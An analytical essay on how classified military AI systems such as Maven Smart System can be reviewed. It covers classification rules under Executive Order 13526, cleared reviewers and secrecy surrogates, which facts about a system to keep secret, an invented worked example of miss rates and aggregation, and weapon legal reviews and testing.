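# Reviewing classified military AI: cleared reviewers, expert committees and the limits of public scrutiny

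## Military AI, official secrecy and the problem of review

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, rank targets, guide weapons and break into computer networks. Governments classify much of what an outsider would need to judge these systems, such as their training data, their error rates and where commanders have used them. Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, because an enemy who learned what a recognition program tends to miss could exploit the gap. But secrecy also keeps voters, journalists and most scientists from finding out whether the systems work and whether their use is lawful. Democracies have usually dealt with this problem by letting a small number of vetted people review secret activity on the public's behalf. They developed this arrangement for spies and covert operations, long before they had to apply it to software that its own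 makers cannot fully explain.

### Four kinds of military AI

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) began Project Maven to use AI to analyze such video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how image recognition software scans live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around each potential target. A human analyst then confirms or corrects the label. Such software can miss a missile launcher or put a box around a school bus, and a reviewer would want to know how often it makes each error and in what weather.

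A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets, plans or actions for a human to decide on. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, built for the department by the software company Palantir. An operator selects a target detected by the AI, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the distance, fuel and time each would need. The operator picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. Every US combatant command uses the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff.

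These numbers measure speed, not how many of the 1,000 targets the software identified correctly. CSIS also states that the system speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates, and its account relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, the supplier.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An old example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into the transmitter. A person decides to launch it and where to send it, but nobody picks the particular radar it attacks. Harpy needs no machine learning, and its targeting rule can be stated in a sentence, so an autonomous weapon can be easy to understand. It would be much harder to understand how a weapon chose its targets if it used a learned image classifier.

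*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported, from documents obtained by The Intercept, that the US Army is trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. The early-stage programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, would use software that moves through a foreign network from device to device until it finds its target, then disables or deletes that target. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told an audience in August 2026 that humans still answer for all risk and that no agent yet takes risks on its own behalf. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran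 of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, found in budget documents that US Cyber Command, which runs such operations across the services, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027.

### How classification works

Congress has legislated on parts of official secrecy in the United States, but presidents have more regularly set policy by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. Barack Obama signed the order now in force, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees it. Other democracies have systems of graded secrecy under their own laws.

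The order sets three levels of classification, based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation may classify information in the first instance. Agencies reported 1,661 such delegations in fiscal 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Everybody else who marks a document copies the marking from an earlier document or looks it up in a classification guide, where an authorised official has listed in advance what is secret and at what level. Whoever writes the guide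 for a new AI programme therefore settles most of the later classification decisions. Guides are supposed to prevent overclassification, but the office's inspectors found deficiencies in eight of the nine they examined in fiscal 2024, a small sample from the Departments of Commerce and State and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Three of the guides either gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left the decision to the person using the guide.

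A security clearance is an official finding, after vetting, that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Under the order, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" before seeing any of them. The order defines a need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorised government function. A computer scientist with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to see a drone's Top Secret test results unless someone in the executive branch, in practice whoever controls the results, agrees that her task requires them. This is awkward for a reviewer, because the people under review help decide what she may see.

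Special access programmes are classified programmes with extra restrictions, open only to people whom officials admit individually. Unless the president authorises someone else, only six senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, or their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. The number of people with access is supposed to stay reasonably small. Even from the Information Security Oversight Office, an agency head may admit only the director and one employee or, for the most sensitive programmes, the director alone, and one person cannot audit a neural network.

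The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, and those who break the rule face sanctions. But it gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court. The executive branch writes the rules, applies them, and decides who may check how it applied them.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, gave the resulting problem its name. Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, describes opaque AI used inside secret government activity. The outer box is classification, which keeps the public from seeing what the government does. The inner box is the AI itself. Engineers can read every number in a trained model, but they generally cannot tell from those numbers why it labelled one vehicle a launcher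 and the next a truck.

In *The Double Black Box*, a short statement of her argument in Just Security, Deeks names four things that overseers want from a government: that it acts lawfully, that it acts effectively, that someone answers for mistakes, and that officials justify what they do. Secrecy already weakens each of these, and Deeks argues that AI weakens them further.

Few secret matters reach a court, so much of the burden of judging whether they are lawful falls on the government's own lawyers. When a system uses AI, those lawyers may be unable to trace its training data, particularly if a contractor trained it, and so may not know whether an agency collected some of the data without a legally required warrant. They also cannot easily see which factors affect the system's output. *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt from the Miller Center, reports that the Office of the Director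 of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, even though the tools were ordinary software and everyone involved held a clearance.

Secrecy reduces effectiveness because it leaves fewer people who might object to a bad idea. Deeks gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers and Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force. AI reduces the number further, because reviewers must also be able to assess the model. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Some officials have presumably learned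 a good deal in the several years since.

The two boxes are easiest to see together when someone tries to assign responsibility. When an American drone strike kills civilians, observers often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. Even if they find out, and learn that a recognition model misread the scene, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the office that accepted it, the unit that used it somewhere it had never been tried, or the operator who trusted it. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". She adds that the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors, so outsiders cannot use it to demand a company's records.

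Officials who act in secret need not defend a policy in public. Deeks (2019) argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that having to give public reasons can improve decisions, deter abuses of authority and keep officials closer to legal standards. Officials can still give reasons privately to a committee or a judge, but one who relied on a model may be able to say little more than that the model gave a high score.

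The opacity of military AI and the secrecy around it each interfere with the usual remedy for the other. Researchers usually deal with opaque software by testing it repeatedly on many kinds of input, instead of looking for its reasons, and rival groups check each other's results. This works best in the open, and classification prevents most of it. Those who oversee secret agencies usually send in someone with a clearance to read the file and question the officials, which works when the officials know why they acted as they did. With a learned model, the cleared reviewer may find that nobody in the agency can explain the model's output either.

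A fair reply is that human judgment is opaque too. An intelligence officer who picks the wrong house may sincerely give a false explanation, and nobody can repeat his decision under the same conditions to check it. A model is easier to examine in this respect, because reviewers can run it on the same image a thousand times, moving a truck or changing the light. But they need the model, the data and the logs, which are classified. If this reply is right, it strengthens the case for giving qualified people access.

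### Who sees, what they see and what they can do

Calls for "transparency" in military AI tend to treat three separate questions as one, and a government can do well on one while doing badly on the others.

Pozen's *Deep Secrecy*, a legal study of how secrets differ in structure, classifies them by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they know it. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even its existence, and shallow when the public knows that a particular piece of information is being withheld. Telling a few scientists and legislators makes a secret shallower even if none of it becomes public, because people with other training and loyalties can then object.

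Anyone can read Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, but it gives little detail. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a largely admiring review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) points out that the directive neither defines "appropriate" nor identifies who does. Cleared overseers can see more, but in several countries the laws that give oversight bodies privileged access to classified material also withhold information about particular operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this trade-off as deliberate. Such a committee might learn in detail how a targeting system works but nothing about an operation in which it failed.

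AI also complicates reporting to Congress. Patel notes that the usual models for informing Congress assume separate, identifiable events, such as a covert action or a troop deployment. A decision-support system may run in the background all day, producing thousands of outputs. Someone has to decide which outputs count as events, and whether legislators should receive the training data, an inventory of systems, case studies or simulations. She doubts that members and their staff could evaluate all of this if they received it.

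Reviewers also differ in what they can do when they find a problem. A legislature can cut off money. A journalist can publish, though usually from incomplete information. When inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office found faulty classification guides, they reported them to the responsible senior official at each agency and proposed corrections. An outside expert with a clearance may only be able to advise, and may have signed an agreement not to discuss what they saw.

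### Secrecy surrogates

A secrecy surrogate is a person or body that checks secret activity on behalf of a public that cannot see it. The term comes from Deeks's *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020). The traditional surrogates in the United States are the congressional committees, the federal courts, and the whistleblowers and leakers inside the government. Deeks argues that all of them fall short. Committees often lack the incentive or experience to press hard, courts defer to the executive's claims about harm, leaks are random and can do damage, and whistleblowers risk retaliation. She adds a newer group of technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, which know things the government needs and can object without disclosing anything. She thinks they can make secret intelligence more accurate, reduce the opportunities for illegal action, and make officials answer to someone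 for their choices.

Deeks acknowledges that the newer surrogates have leverage only while the government needs their cooperation. A 2026 dispute tested this. Anthropic, whose language model Claude powered parts of Maven Smart System, refused to let the Pentagon remove contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required Pentagon vendors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply classified networks. In 2025, Patel had thought technology companies unlikely to restrain the government at all. Anthropic did try, but through contract terms on the use of its model, which is very different from examining a strike.

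The standard proposal for classified military AI is to use a cleared reviewer, a surrogate chosen for the purpose who is outside a programme's chain of command and has the clearance and access to examine it. The public has to believe, without being able to check, that the reviewer saw the material that mattered, although officials had a say in what she needed to know. It also has to believe that she understood the material, that she was willing to raise objections, and that somebody acted on what she found. The reviewer may herself be trusting a contractor's description of its training data or a test team's choice of test cases. The public may then get a sentence saying that a qualified person has examined the system and is satisfied, which would read much the same after a careful review as after a poor one. Even Deeks, who thinks surrogates do some good, calls her conclusions tentative,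 because unclassified evidence of what surrogates have changed is so hard to obtain.

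## Deciding what about a military AI system has to stay secret

American officials classify individual pieces of information rather than whole weapons or programmes. The Defense Department's manual for these officials, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), requires a definite level for each piece and forbids entries such as "Unclassified to Secret". The department can therefore publish the price of a targeting system while keeping its target list Top Secret. If reviewers accept "the system is classified" as a reason to withhold everything about it, they accept more secrecy than the rules require.

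### The legal test

Barack Obama's 2009 order still stands. Michael Thomas, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that it defines the rules for all three levels of classification. Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
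2. The US government owns or controls the information, or it was the government or someone working for it that produced the information.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight subjects. They include weapons systems, military operations, intelligence methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security.
4. The official determines that one could reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

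Almost everything about a military AI system meets the third condition, so in practice most decisions depend on the fourth. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is in doubt about the level must choose the lower one. The official must also set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away. For AI, a natural event would be the model's retirement, unless its successor has the same weaknesses.

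The order prohibits classifying information to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. The ban covers only the motive for classifying, so embarrassing facts can still be kept secret for a legitimate reason. Suppose a recognition model overlooks tanks with hay bales on top. The flaw would embarrass whoever bought the model, but an enemy could also use it to hide tanks. An official may lawfully classify the flaw to keep it from the enemy, even if they are also relieved to avoid the embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell which reason led to the decision.

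One way to check is to ask whether the official would have classified the same figure if it had been flattering. The manual's questions for officials include whether to make a system's performance known "as a show of force" or protect it to avoid revealing weaknesses. Choosing on this basis makes military sense, since a good figure may deter an enemy and a bad one may encourage him. But a department that does so consistently will publish its successes and classify its failures, even if nobody intends a cover-up. The public record on Maven, which has impressive numbers for speed and none for error, is consistent with such a policy but does not prove that officials followed one.

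### Sorting a system item by item

The table applies the damage test to twelve kinds of information. Its last column gives a reasonable starting point, which the facts of a particular programme could change.

| Item | What an adversary would gain | What a reviewer or citizen would lose without it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Warning, and time to prepare a defence | Any chance to ask about the system | Public, unless surprise is the main advantage |
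| Purpose | A hint about which forces or networks to protect | Knowledge of whether it picks targets or schedules repairs, and so how strict a review it needs | Public in general terms |
| Cost | The rough scale and pace of the programme | A way to judge value, and how much goes on testing | Public as a total |
| Governing policy | Limits to exploit, such as an exact distance from hospitals at which it holds fire | The standard for judging any use of it | Public, except exact engagement limits |
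| Supplier | Companies and staff to spy on | Conflicts of interest, past failures, and someone to hold responsible | Public |
| Training data | What the sensors can see, where they have looked, and where to plant misleading examples | Whether the data resemble the place of use, and whether anyone collected them illegally | Public description, cleared access to the data |
| Model weights | A working copy to use and to attack in private | The ability to test the model independently | Cleared access |
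| Overall performance | A rough idea of how much to fear it | Whether it works well enough to use at all | Public |
| Performance under specific conditions | Instructions for hiding | Whether commanders use it where it fails | Cleared access |
| Known failure modes | Ready-made tricks and decoys | Whether officials knew of a danger before an accident | Cleared access until repaired |
| Target sets | Whom and what to move, and perhaps which informant gave them away | Whether the targets were lawful | Cleared access, with later release where safe |
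| Incident records | Locations, tactics and evidence of weak spots | Whether it harmed the wrong people, and whether anyone fixed the cause | Public account of the harm, cleared access to technical detail |

The department's manual lists accuracy, limitations, failure rates, target data and test results among the things officials should consider protecting, but each item must still pass the damage test.

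Officials already disclose much of the table's upper half. The department itself announced which companies' AI would run on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, compared the models when speaking to reporters. He thought that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. His remarks give some information about performance, but not about whether any of the models is accurate. Contracts are harder to get. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), and suppliers can withhold material as trade secrets.

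Under the manual, officials cannot classify unmodified off-the-shelf commercial hardware, even when it becomes a critical part of a classified weapon, although they can classify the fact that the weapon contains it. By the same reasoning, they could not classify an ordinary language model that a company sells to the public, but they could classify the fact that a particular unit uses it for a particular task.

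Training data are harder to sort. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) warns that too much openness about how systems work could show attackers how to poison their data. For example, an enemy who knew that a model was trained on commercial satellite images of a certain port could place decoys there. But a reviewer can learn a good deal from the type of sensor, the broad region, the years covered and the legal basis for collection, none of which identifies the port. Marijan expects many military uses of AI to remain secret and argues for "translucency" in those that matter most to global security. Sorting training data in this way could provide roughly that.

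The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target, and RAND, a research organisation, describes them as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Someone who stole the weights of a targeting model could try thousands of camouflage patterns against it on their own computers until one worked.

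### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a recognition model has to find mobile missile launchers. Testers show it 1,000 images, each containing one launcher, and count how many it misses. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Images | Launchers missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear weather | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Open ground, rain or fog | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Under camouflage netting, clear weather | 150 | 18 | 12% |
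| Under camouflage netting, rain or fog | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| **All images** | **1,000** | **80** | **8%** |

The department could probably publish the 8 per cent figure. An enemy would learn from it that the model usually finds launchers, which they presumably suspected already, but would not learn how to avoid detection.

The separate rows, however, would show an enemy how to hide his launchers from the model. He could expect it to miss one launcher in 50 if he left them in the open on clear days, but 30 in 50 if he put them under nets and exposed them only in rain or fog. Every army knows that nets and fog help, so an official could not justify classifying that much. But the rows also show that the model still finds about nine launchers in ten when there is only a net or only fog, and misses more than half when there are both. An official could describe the damage from disclosing this, as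 the order requires, in one sentence.

The published figure could also badly mislead a citizen, because it depends on what the testers chose to photograph. Only a fifth of the launchers in the test were under nets. If an enemy netted all of its launchers and half the days were wet, the model would miss 36 per cent of them. A cleared reviewer therefore has to see the rows and compare the mix of test images with the conditions in which commanders use the model. She also needs the false alarm figures, since a miss rate doesn't measure how often the model marks a school bus as a launcher.

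### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Now suppose that the department publishes the 8 per cent and mentions that a fifth of the launchers were under nets. The next year it tests the same model on a harder set of images, with half the launchers under nets, and publishes a miss rate of 14 per cent. Write *u* for the percentage missed without nets and *n* for the percentage missed under them. If the weather was similar in both tests, then:

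0.8*u* + 0.2*n* = 8

0.5*u* + 0.5*n* = 14

The solution is *u* = 4 and *n* = 24. Neither announcement disclosed the effect of netting, but anyone who kept both can calculate that a net makes a launcher six times as likely to escape.

This is the aggregation argument, and the executive order contains a version of it. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the ordinary test for classification. AI makes the danger worse because software can search and combine far more public information than a team of analysts could. Under the department's manual, officials are now to consider whether a capability is susceptible to "data aggregation from artificial intelligence".

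Almost any fact might reveal something when combined with another, so the argument, used loosely, could justify withholding a system's budget, its supplier's name or the date of a test. An official can make the argument without knowing what an adversary already knows, and an outsider cannot disprove the danger without seeing the secret. Under the manual, officials may not release even an unclassified classification guide to the public, on the ground that its contents might add up to something sensitive. The public therefore generally cannot read the guide that lists which facts about a system are officially secret and why.

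Under the order's wording, a reviewer can insist that an official who relies on aggregation name the items, state what they reveal together and describe the damage. For the invented launcher tests, two lines of algebra are enough. An official who can only suggest that an enemy might combine the figure with something else has not met this requirement. The rule also covers the compilation and leaves each item unclassified, so it gives no reason to withhold the first year's 8 per cent.

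Testers may also have a simpler remedy than secrecy, which is to keep the same mix of conditions every year. Later figures would then show whether the model is improving without giving an enemy a second equation to solve.

### What officials admit about overclassification

The government has acknowledged for years that it classifies too much. The White House's *Making Classification a Two-Way Street* described Obama's order as attacking overclassification "in numerous ways". One of the order's remedies was a periodic review of all classification guides. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand guides when Obama signed the order, and hoped the reviews would remove many obsolete secrets.

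Officials still describe the problem in similar terms. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that in an August 2026 notice the Air Force blamed the existing manual process for high error rates, frequent overclassification and outdated documents, and put the department's backlog at roughly 140 million pages of paper. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the department's procedures led to "incorrect classifications" and kept others from using vital data.

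These admissions are striking because they come from people with good reason to defend the system. But both documents also argue for replacing it with new software, and people who want to buy a replacement tend to be frank about the faults of what they have. Lawrence's account of them contains no figure for the share of documents that officials overclassify. The inspections that found faults in eight of nine guides are better evidence in one respect, because the inspectors were not proposing a purchase, though none of those guides came from the armed services.

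A cleared reviewer can challenge overclassification. Under the order, agencies must encourage authorised holders of information, including those outside the agency, to challenge a classification they believe is wrong, and must protect them from retribution. A challenger can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. But Thomas wrote in August 2026 that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The backlog includes requests from the public, and it shows how slow the process is rather than how often agencies classify information wrongly. Delay alone may make an appeal useless to a reviewer who has only a few months to examine a model that its makers will soon replace. Thomas has told the panel's staff to look for cases that could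 settle the classification of a whole category of information at once. A ruling on the overall error rates of recognition models, for example, would help reviewers far more than a ruling on a single document.

### The October 2026 pilot

Feinberg's memorandum, issued on 5 October 2026, ordered a trial of AI in classification decisions. Within six months the department is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The civilian head of the Air Force runs the pilot. Lawrence reports that if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

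The work is moving quickly. The Air Force asked companies for information about such a system on 28 August and gave them until 4 September to reply, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. By 24 November, Federal News Network had published *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). The department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

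The executive order reserves these decisions for authorised officials, so software cannot lawfully make them. The memorandum's word "reference" allows for a lawful arrangement in which the software finds the relevant rule or proposes a level and a named official decides. But the official may not really be deciding, because someone who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may stop reading them, as an operator may with a list of suggested targets.

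Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both overprotection and underprotection, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. But he worried that the software could make mistakes faster, that allies with weaker security might receive secrets by accident, and that quicker declassification would give adversaries more pieces of information to combine. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

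A good version of ACME would help reviewers of military AI. It could find two guides that treat the same error rate differently, or check a proposed release against everything the department has already published, which hardly any official has time to do. But software that learns from past markings would also learn past overclassification and apply it very consistently. A careful trial would give the same documents to ACME and to several officials working separately, and count both leaks and unnecessary classification, because software that classified everything would get a perfect score if only leaks counted.

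### When a model learns from classified data

Training a language model changes its weights in response to the data. The weights do not change when the model reads a classified report to answer a question, although the answer may be classified.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The department would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

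It is unclear whether the weights would then be classified. Under the order, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document and apply the longest period of secrecy among the sources. Federal regulations impose the same duty on contractors. The drafters presumably had reports and slides in mind, and a file of several billion numbers does not clearly count as a summary.

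There is good reason to treat it as one, though. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) showed that a trained classifier can give away facts about its training data. A second classifier, trained to examine the first, could reveal, for instance, that most of the voices used to train a speech system were female or had a certain accent. A military classifier might similarly reveal that most of its training pictures of a new missile were taken from one angle, and so by one sensor. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification", but this is the company's opinion, not a rule. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) requires organisations to protect training data and outputs, and recommends checking whether a system's outputs call for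 a different security category, but it explicitly does not cover most differences of classification.

A security officer with no clear rule will probably be cautious and give a model's weights the highest classification of anything in the training data. Officials can mark a report paragraph by paragraph and remove the secret paragraphs, but engineers cannot easily remove what a model learned from one surveillance report. A single Top Secret source could therefore put the entire model off limits to a reviewer with a Secret clearance. If the data came from several special access programmes, the reviewer might need separate admission to each.

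Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the Defense Department could give classified facts to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

Even when a model's weights are secret, its supplier, cost and overall miss rate must each meet the damage test separately to be kept secret. The department could also keep a version trained only on unclassified data and let many more people examine it. Their results would apply to the version in use only if the classified training had not changed the behaviour they tested, and checking that would require access to both versions.

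## The reviews defence ministries already carry out themselves

Military lawyers, senior officials and test teams have normally examined a new weapon before a cleared reviewer sees it. Their papers are usually the best place to start, because a reviewer with a few months cannot repeat years of testing. The table lists the main checks roughly in order. The senior review is an American requirement for autonomous weapons, while most large armed forces have some version of the other checks.

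| Check | Main question | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Would using the weapon break international law? | The legal opinion, its conditions, and the description of the weapon that the lawyer relied on |
| Senior review | Can commanders exercise enough judgment over the force it uses? | Submissions, signed approvals and waivers |
| Developmental testing | Does it meet its specification? | Requirements, test plans and raw results |
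| Operational testing | Does it work for ordinary troops in realistic conditions? | Test reports and lists of known shortfalls |
| Monitoring after fielding | Does it still work? | Logs, operators' corrections, software versions and incident reports |

### Legal review

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Germany have ratified the protocol. The United States and India have not, but the US Defense Department has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974 under its own policy.

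The lawyer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. She can answer these questions about a rifle from a description and some ballistics data, but the answer for a weapon that picks its own targets depends partly on how often it mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, and the law sets no acceptable error rate. A lawyer might reasonably approve the same weapon for the open sea and reject it for a town. An outside reviewer therefore needs to read the conditions attached to the opinion and check whether commanders have kept to them.

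Lawyers often give their first opinion early, while changing the design is still cheap, so they may have to rely only on the supplier's predictions. Article 36 also does not specify when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. Many updates fall somewhere between correcting a small bug, which presumably does not make it one, and adding a new class of targets, which presumably does.

The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews. American military lawyers have published a few, including reviews of combat shotguns and sniper ammunition, but ministries generally treat them as confidential legal advice. Even a reviewer with the right clearance may not see them, because a ministry may refuse to hand over legal advice whether or not it contains secrets.

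### Senior review and the software it misses

For autonomous weapons, the department's Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe its two stages in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence act. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before forces use it in operations, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need", but Congress now requires the department to report any waiver.

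The directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment does not require a person to control each shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A new American version of the radar-hunting Harpy could meet the standard this way.

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends mainly on who selects the target. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and determine when the weapon fires, as long as the operator chooses among them. Semi-autonomous weapons must follow the directive's general rules on design and testing, but they do not need senior review. Some defensive systems that fire by themselves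 under human supervision, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, are also exempt from senior review.

Decision-support systems largely fall outside the directive for this reason. In Maven Smart System, an operator chooses from the targets that the software has detected. The general rules apply if the department regards the software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the directive may not apply if the department regards it as an information system that passes orders to weapons. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the Army could develop its hacking agents without this review, even if the agents choose their own targets.

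There is some logic to the exemption, because a person who can reject a bad suggestion is a real safeguard. How good a safeguard depends on how long the person has. The 1,000 or more strikes on the first day of the war in Iran averaged at least one every 86 seconds. Many operators shared the work, and staff had perhaps prepared some of the targets weeks before, so nobody can work out from this figure how long anyone spent on a strike. The logs would show it, but the directive's test is whether an operator selected the target, and an operator who clicks "approve" after two seconds has done so. [Drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, but this distinction still stands.]

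### Testing and monitoring

Engineers carry out developmental testing as they build a system, to check whether it meets the specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions resembling war. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to judge operational tests independently of the services that want the weapons. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the office's creation followed years of embarrassments, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle.

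Testers can fail a system only against a written requirement. If no one required a recognition model to record which version produced each label, the test report may be entirely favourable even though a reviewer could not later reconstruct a mistake. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department get testers' advice while planning how to buy a weapon. The department agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026.

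Testers who start work after an AI contract is signed may find that the government never bought the right to see or share what they need. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a civilian case in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some outputs of a mapping model with its partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it awarded the contract.

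Monitoring matters more for AI than for a rifle because a model's accuracy can fall even if the model stays the same. It will miss more launchers if the enemy starts hiding them under nets, or if it is used in a country with different trucks. Operators' corrections, the obvious data to watch, reveal false alarms much better than misses. If the software marks a school bus as a launcher, the analyst can correct the label and the log records the correction, but if it misses a launcher, there is no label to correct and the log shows no error. To find the misses, somebody has to search by hand through a sample of the images in which the software found nothing. A reviewer should ask who does this and how often.

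Some ministries report publicly on their own checks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), written by its senior officers for responsible AI, covers the ministry's policy and its progress since 2024. Such reports are useful, but the officials who write them also choose which questions to answer. The United States has an outside auditor that can ask different questions.

### What auditors found in ten AI projects

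The department's own standards for AI are called Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, traces them from ethical principles adopted in 2020 to a 2021 memorandum with six "tenets" and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and agencies are responsible for following it.

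GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the armed services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command among them. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

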